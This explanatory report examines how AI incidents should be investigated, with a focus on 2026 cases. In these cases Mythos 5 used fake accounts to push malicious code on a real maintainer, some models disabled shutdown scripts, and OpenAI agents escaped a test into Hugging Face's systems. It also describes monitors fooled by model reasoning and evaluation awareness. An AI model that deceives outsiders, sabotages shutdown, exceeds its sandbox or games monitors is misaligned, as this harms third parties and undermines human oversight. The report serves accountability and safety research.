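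The method can go wrong in at least two ways. If the agent had both aims and either alone would have led to the deletion, securing one at a time would leave the deletion rate high, so investigators should also secure both together. The change must also be narrow, because it can affect more than the aim being tested. For example, telling an agent that its supervisors cannot read the log may make it suspect a test.

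The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which would also stop heating if the room were going to be warm anyway. That is a fair objection if the question is whether a machine deserves blame, but an investigator who wants to prevent a recurrence mostly needs to know what the behaviour was directed at, and the definition is enough for that.

### The test of July 2026

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of advanced models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet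 across 122 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts runs rather than instances, and finds that Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, had nothing to do with the exercise. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

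AISI's own choices contributed to the model's behaviour, and AISI conceded that its design had "to some degree" enabled it. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Cyber Daily reports that the tasks were also misconfigured and had no apparent solution. The model's instructions were not to give up if its first approach failed, and nobody had told it to stay off the internet.

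A fairly innocent explanation is also possible. Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought the exercise's designers had invented them. If it really believed the maintainer was fictional, its case resembles that of the Iranian operator who deliberately fired at Flight 752 after misidentifying it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not know when the agent had realized it was acting in the real world.

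### What the replays changed

If Mythos 5 attacked because of a mistake about the maintainer, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full report. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its history and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. It then made up to 16 further edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. When the team replayed the task from the edited summary, a second AI system imitated the replies of outside computers, so the replays affected no one.

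The team tested Mythos 5 at each of nine levels, from no further edits to all 16, with 25 runs per level and up to 50 turns per run. It counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, the team gave the model the same summaries and asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

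After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 edits in place.

The team then added a section ordering the model not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that the order did not always work, which is a serious failure, but the drop is just as informative. One of the 16 edits had already placed the maintainer outside the authorised targets. The direct order changed the model's behaviour far more than facts about who would suffer, which had no visible effect. Because the sample is small, the true rate of continuing after the order could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

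Mistaken identity is therefore a poor explanation for the attack, but the replays have limits. The edited summary still contained the model's own list of next steps, which included continuing the attack on the maintainer. The model may have persisted partly because it tends to follow its own notes, and replays with the plan deleted would show how much. The team also varied what the model knew about its target, but didn't run a replay in which it would get the flag anyway. In Ward's terms, if the attack stopped in that replay, getting the flag was the aim.

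The evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task is indirect. When asked, it increasingly answered that the attack would help solve the challenge. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was the likely motivation but add that it is hard to analyse. However, the model continued even after an edit added the information that this route would not lead to the flag, which does not fit this explanation well.

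On this evidence, investigators could write that Mythos 5 attacked the project on purpose, probably to complete its assignment, and that it continued despite having information that showed a real person would suffer. If a human had continued in this way, it would legally be recklessness. Nothing published indicates that harming the maintainer was itself an aim, or that the model had a goal unrelated to the exercise.

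### Reasons that all point one way

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

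The team calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended partly on what would let it carry on. Their best evidence is that Mythos 5 stated more often that the maintainer was simulated as an attack went on, even though the new information mostly pointed the other way. The team gave another model, Claude Opus 5, only the commands and results from the 25 runs. It judged that the new information pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, towards a link in 1 and neither way in 6.

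The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so a bad argument was more likely to end in the wrong answer, "simulated". A fairer test would include exercises in which the designers had invented the maintainer. If Mythos 5 then made as many errors in the opposite direction, it would just be bad at telling real maintainers from invented ones. Järviniemi and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

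### Where AISI and Anthropic differ

Anthropic and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their accounts are not fully independent. They agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they tested. Anthropic called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a stronger judgement than AISI's. That phrase would not fit if the model sincerely but mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, because bluffing an invented character in a game is not dishonest.

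XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies a more important disagreement, over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. AISI tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a tempting target outside the challenge's scope.

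| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
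| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but if obstacles stopped it, it might deliver one where the obstacles are lower. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because three-quarters of its runs reached the model's text limit before the exercise ended.

Anthropic's newer models wrote much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits people set. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. In a September 2026 assessment of four other incidents, Anthropic favoured training as the explanation. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is some evidence for its view, but it does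 not rule out that the newer models behaved better because they suspected a test.

AISI and Anthropic also differ on where the problem came from. AISI's team suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but the biased reasoning did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training exercises did not directly reward it. Anthropic has the better evidence, since AISI had no access to the training data, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer.

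### The dispute over models that resisted being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down its computer. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign of a drive for self-preservation.

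Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, proposed a more mundane explanation, that the model had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and hadn't been told which took priority. When they reran the experiment with a sentence stating that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

Palisade responded by testing more models and more wordings of the instructions. Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown in many models but not in all, and in some conditions a model sabotaged the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which models are supposed to treat as more authoritative. Ambiguity therefore cannot fully explain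 why these models resisted shutdown.

A model that ignores a clear instruction may be trying to finish its maths problems rather than to survive. Investigators could use Ward's definition to tell these aims apart by running two sets of replays. In the first, somebody else will finish the problems even if the model is shut down. In the second, the shutdown stops the work, but a copy of the model keeps running elsewhere. If resistance falls only in the first set, the model was trying to complete the task. Palisade found that resistance rose when the shutdown notice added that the model would never run again. This gives some support to the survival theory, but such a dramatic statement may also prompt the model to imitate stories about machines that resist being shut down.

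The DeepMind explanation is the best supported for o3 in the original experiment, because changing one sentence removed the behaviour. The behaviour could still cause harm, because people write ambiguous instructions every day, and a model that resolves the ambiguity by disabling its off switch has a fault that needs fixing.

### The warning from ape language research

In the 1970s several research teams taught sign language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird", and admirers concluded that she had invented a word. She may have been naming the water and the bird separately. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs repeated ones the teachers had just made.

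Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared this episode with research on AI "scheming" in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They argued that the newer field was repeating the older one's mistakes by attributing human traits too readily, relying on striking anecdotes and lacking a clear theory of what would count as evidence. The early reaction to Palisade's result fits this description well. A report on the July incident would fit it too if it consisted only of the fake accounts and a few sinister lines of reasoning.

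Terrace learned the truth about the chimpanzee Nim's signing by checking what had happened just before each sign. AISI's investigators could go further because replay let them change what came before the model's action and count the results, turning an anecdote into an experiment. An isolated case also matters in safety work, because one successful attack on a real software project would have done the same damage whether or not "intended" was the right word for it.

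Summerfield's warning still applies to how investigators describe their findings. The term "motivated reasoning" comes from human psychology and is useful here only as a label for a measurable pattern, such as answers that drift away from the evidence. The excerpts of reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues print also deserve little weight, since the team says it cherry-picked them for clarity.

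### Replays and recorders

Aviation investigators can repeat tests on machines, as they did when they tried to reproduce SilkAir 185's dive in simulators, but they cannot rerun a pilot's decisions. They see a single flight and cannot tell whether the same pilot on the same day would usually have done the same thing. A single outcome can differ greatly from the usual one. In one of the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, a research model broke into outside systems, realised that they were real and stopped. The model seemed to have sound judgement, but when investigators restarted it from points in that run, it usually went on attacking.

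Replays can also resolve ambiguities that wreckage would leave. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. When Anthropic added clues to the replay that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it had probably attacked partly because it wrongly assumed it had permission. Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems in another of these incidents, stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

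Evaluation awareness can make all this unreliable. A pilot who flies a reconstruction in a simulator knows that he cannot die, and a model that recognises a replay may likewise behave differently than it did in the incident. It may attack more freely if it thinks its surroundings are fake, or behave better if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct. In 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, and AISI left the model out of its main analysis of the incident replays because of similar doubts.

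Investigators cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of its answers. The question may have suggested the idea in some cases, while in others the model may have suspected a test without writing so. A model's statement that it is in a simulation also doesn't show that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that such statements also occur during ordinary use, appearing in 0.76% of the internal traffic OpenAI examined.

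A model's written reasoning is closer to a pilot's own statement than to a cockpit voice recording. A cockpit microphone picks up a seat belt buckle or a pilot's breathing whether or not the pilot wants it to. A model writes its reasoning on the way to its next action. That text can leave out things that influenced the result, and training may have shaped it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

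In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had apparently attacked real targets in the belief that these were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed on the basis of the model's own words. Automated monitors can make the same mistake. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 attack in Anthropic's own set of incidents because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Investigators would do better to establish what the model did from the command log before they read its explanation.

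## AI incidents: who investigates, and whether the no-blame rule fits

AISI investigated an attack that began in its own test, and Anthropic investigated the conduct of its own model. In aviation, an airline or manufacturer can take part in a crash investigation but cannot lead it or decide the cause. As of December 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union all lack an independent body whose job is to investigate AI incidents.

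A larger incident in July 2026 shows how much then depends on the company involved. During an internal hacking test, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and code. They were trying to steal the test's solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

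### Who must report, and to whom

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Who enforces | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | AI Office of the European Commission | Without undue delay | The Commission | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is disrupted | The same authority | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
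| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Attorney General | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Attorney General | From January 2027 |

The EU counts an AI incident as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for the high-risk category, which covers uses such as hiring and medical devices. The reporting article requires the provider to investigate. As an accident investigator would expect, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

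California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models. If an incident poses an imminent danger to life, they must tell a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The state's public records law does not cover incident reports, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary. EU authorities must also protect confidential information. Unlike Annex 13, none of these laws requires anyone to publish a full account of what caused an incident. OpenAI published a long technical report after the Hugging Face attack, but Platformer points out that the company was not obliged to disclose so much.

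In Europe, the authority that receives a company's incident report can also fine the company. California separates the two roles, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. The Office of Emergency Services may also pass reports to other state agencies. A company's lawyers will therefore probably draft its report with a possible penalty in mind. A report written that way may be acceptable as a short notification, but it is a poor source for learning why the incident happened.

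### California's deception category

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

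Only this one of the four could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, and even that is doubtful. The agents were in a test designed to elicit hacking, though not of outsiders, and it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI or only tried to fool an automated scorer. Mythos 5's attack during AISI's test fits even less well, because it tried to deceive outsiders, not its developer.

The category also requires a developer to assess deception before it knows whether it has to report. Annex 13 avoids this because its definition of an accident does not depend on intent. A better trigger for AI reporting would be an event directly visible in the logs, such as an agent disabling a monitor or acting on computers outside its test.

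### Evaluators who work inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them.

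METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, tested these terms. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to supply the missing material. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

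The NTSB also withheld some of its China Eastern records as commercially sensitive, but it did so as a public agency acting under a statute, and the requester could appeal.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The details vary:

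- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to subvert their developer's controls.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
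- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually explicit about its terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It sends its unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased prototype took part in the Hugging Face attack, so investigators working under these terms could not have published what they learned about that prototype.

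Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but finds that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the more basic objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also criticises the close social ties between the two organisations. The ties are worth disclosing, as METR does, but the revocable access matters more, because investigators who can lose their access have a reason to be tactful even if they have no friends at the company. The METR team differs in this respect from the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares it, since a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

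### The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Embedded evaluators mostly look for problems before an accident. The closest AI has come to an outside accident investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote 91 pages on how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

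OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the three investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, although Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not run it or carry out counterfactual replays on it. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to analyse it, including one that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the model doing the analysis understated how deceptive an agent's action had been.

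This left the cause largely unexamined, but it doesn't make the report unreliable about what the agents did. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about the restrictions on the investigators, according to TechSpot.

### Proposals for an investigation board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. In July 2026 METR proposed a less ambitious institutional change, but in more detail. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

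A board would also need companies to keep records that help explain an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups: the system itself, including its training; the context, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. The paper asks developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and to share them with investigators on request. To replay an incident, a board would also need the exact version of the model. Deleting or locking away a model after an incident may be a sensible way to prevent further harm, but the company should have to preserve a copy that investigators can run in isolation.

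One objection is that the science is too young. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 review, describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". That is true, but the NTSB also developed its methods by investigating accidents. Another objection is that most of the experts work for the AI companies. The NTSB has the same difficulty with aircraft and manages it through its party system.

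The number of incidents is harder to deal with. METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in a single report on four companies, so a board would have to choose which cases to investigate, perhaps starting with those where an agent affected outsiders or disabled its monitoring. The board would also need a firm legal basis. The American Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 on the NTSB's model, could not compel anyone to give evidence, and in January 2025 the government dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation.

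A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. Government evaluators would be much harder to dismiss than METR's. But if the regulator also investigated accidents, it would have to judge its own supervision, which is why Annex 13 requires an independent investigation authority. A bipartisan House bill would rely on security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Rep. Lieu's office. California's legislature has passed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Such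 audits may prevent accidents, but they do not replace an investigation afterwards.

### When a finding of intent excuses the developer

When a pilot crashes an aircraft on purpose, its manufacturer usually avoids blame. An AI developer might hope to avoid blame in the same way if investigators found that its model had "intended" an attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that headlines about machines going rogue distracted from the real problem. Critics quoted by Fortune objected to calling the agents "civilizations" because the word drew attention away from OpenAI's lax security and monitoring.

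California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm at all, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much fault belongs to others. The law does not affect how a company describes an incident to the public or how an investigator writes a report.

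Investigators should still report what a model was trying to do when they have good evidence, because the remedy depends on it. An agent that attacks a stranger because it mistakes the stranger for part of a test needs better information, but an agent that carries on after learning the truth needs different training. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which does not make the pilot, an AI developer makes both the model and the conditions that shaped its behaviour. A finding of intent is therefore a finding about the developer's product, and investigators should also explain how training produced the behaviour and why nobody stopped it. After the Germanwings crash, the BEA similarly examined the medical system that had let the co-pilot fly as well as his intent.

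### Human misuse, and negligence behind a model's conduct

When a person uses an AI system to commit a crime, the existing division of labour between police and safety investigators works fairly well. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a think-tank analysis, mentions a cyber-espionage campaign in which Claude carried out most of the operations under human direction. In such a case, the police or security services should lead, while safety investigators examine why the model's safeguards failed.

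When a model acts by itself, there is no equivalent suspect. Representative Ted Lieu of California wrote in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. Nobody can prosecute the agents, but a person may have been negligent. IAPS cites media reports that OpenAI was warned its training approach could lead to such incidents. If those reports are correct, investigators need to know who received the warning and what they did about it.

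An autonomous agent and a human hacker can look exactly alike to the victim, so Hugging Face was right to call the FBI. Many AI incidents will probably be investigated first as crimes and turn out to be something else. The American aviation rule would be a useful model in one respect, because suspected carelessness alone does not transfer the lead to the FBI. But the rule has no procedure for returning the lead to safety investigators, and AI incidents would need one more often than aviation accidents do. Once the logs show that no person directed the agent, the safety investigators should take over, and prosecutors could still pursue negligence separately.

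### What a no-blame rule should protect

Aviation's argument for protecting records is that people would otherwise be less willing to talk to investigators. An AI model's logs exist whether or not anyone is later punished, so there is little reason to keep them, or the model's instructions and training records, from a court, except to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. These records resemble raw flight data, which Annex 13 does not protect.

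An AI company's engineers are in much the same position as a mechanic who left a bolt loose. Someone who turned off a safeguard to meet a deadline, or saw an alert and ignored it, may be the only person who can explain why, and will say less if she could lose her job over the explanation. A board should protect her interview from use in lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings, except where there is evidence of wilful misconduct. By contrast, Apollo's terms let it publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These terms give OpenAI control over what its staff have said, but do not protect them from being disciplined by OpenAI for saying it.

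If developers had to compensate victims regardless of the model's intentions, as the draft SAFE AI Act appears to envisage, they would gain less by arguing about those intentions but would have more reason to keep small incidents quiet. Mandatory reporting, with penalties for concealment and protection for people who explain what went wrong, would work better than a general promise not to blame the company.

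### Where aviation is a poor guide

An AI model's tendencies may be present in every running copy, so a finding about one agent can require action on thousands of others within hours. In this respect, the finding is more like the discovery of a cracked wing part, which other aircraft may share, than a pilot's suicide, because the pilot's intentions die with him. Waiting a year for a final report would be dangerous, so a board would have to publish early warnings about the model's behaviour while it was still investigating the cause.

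Annex 13 also bases the choice of lead investigator on where the aircraft crashed. An AI agent can run in one country, attack a computer in another and belong to a company in a third, and no treaty determines which country should investigate. In the Mythos 5 case, AISI and Anthropic each had reasons to consider the other's role more important. AISI's position was a little like that of a state whose own forces may have caused a crash. For such cases, ICAO's 2026 guidance suggests delegating the investigation or inviting observers. Anthropic could not serve as a neutral observer because it was the other interested party.
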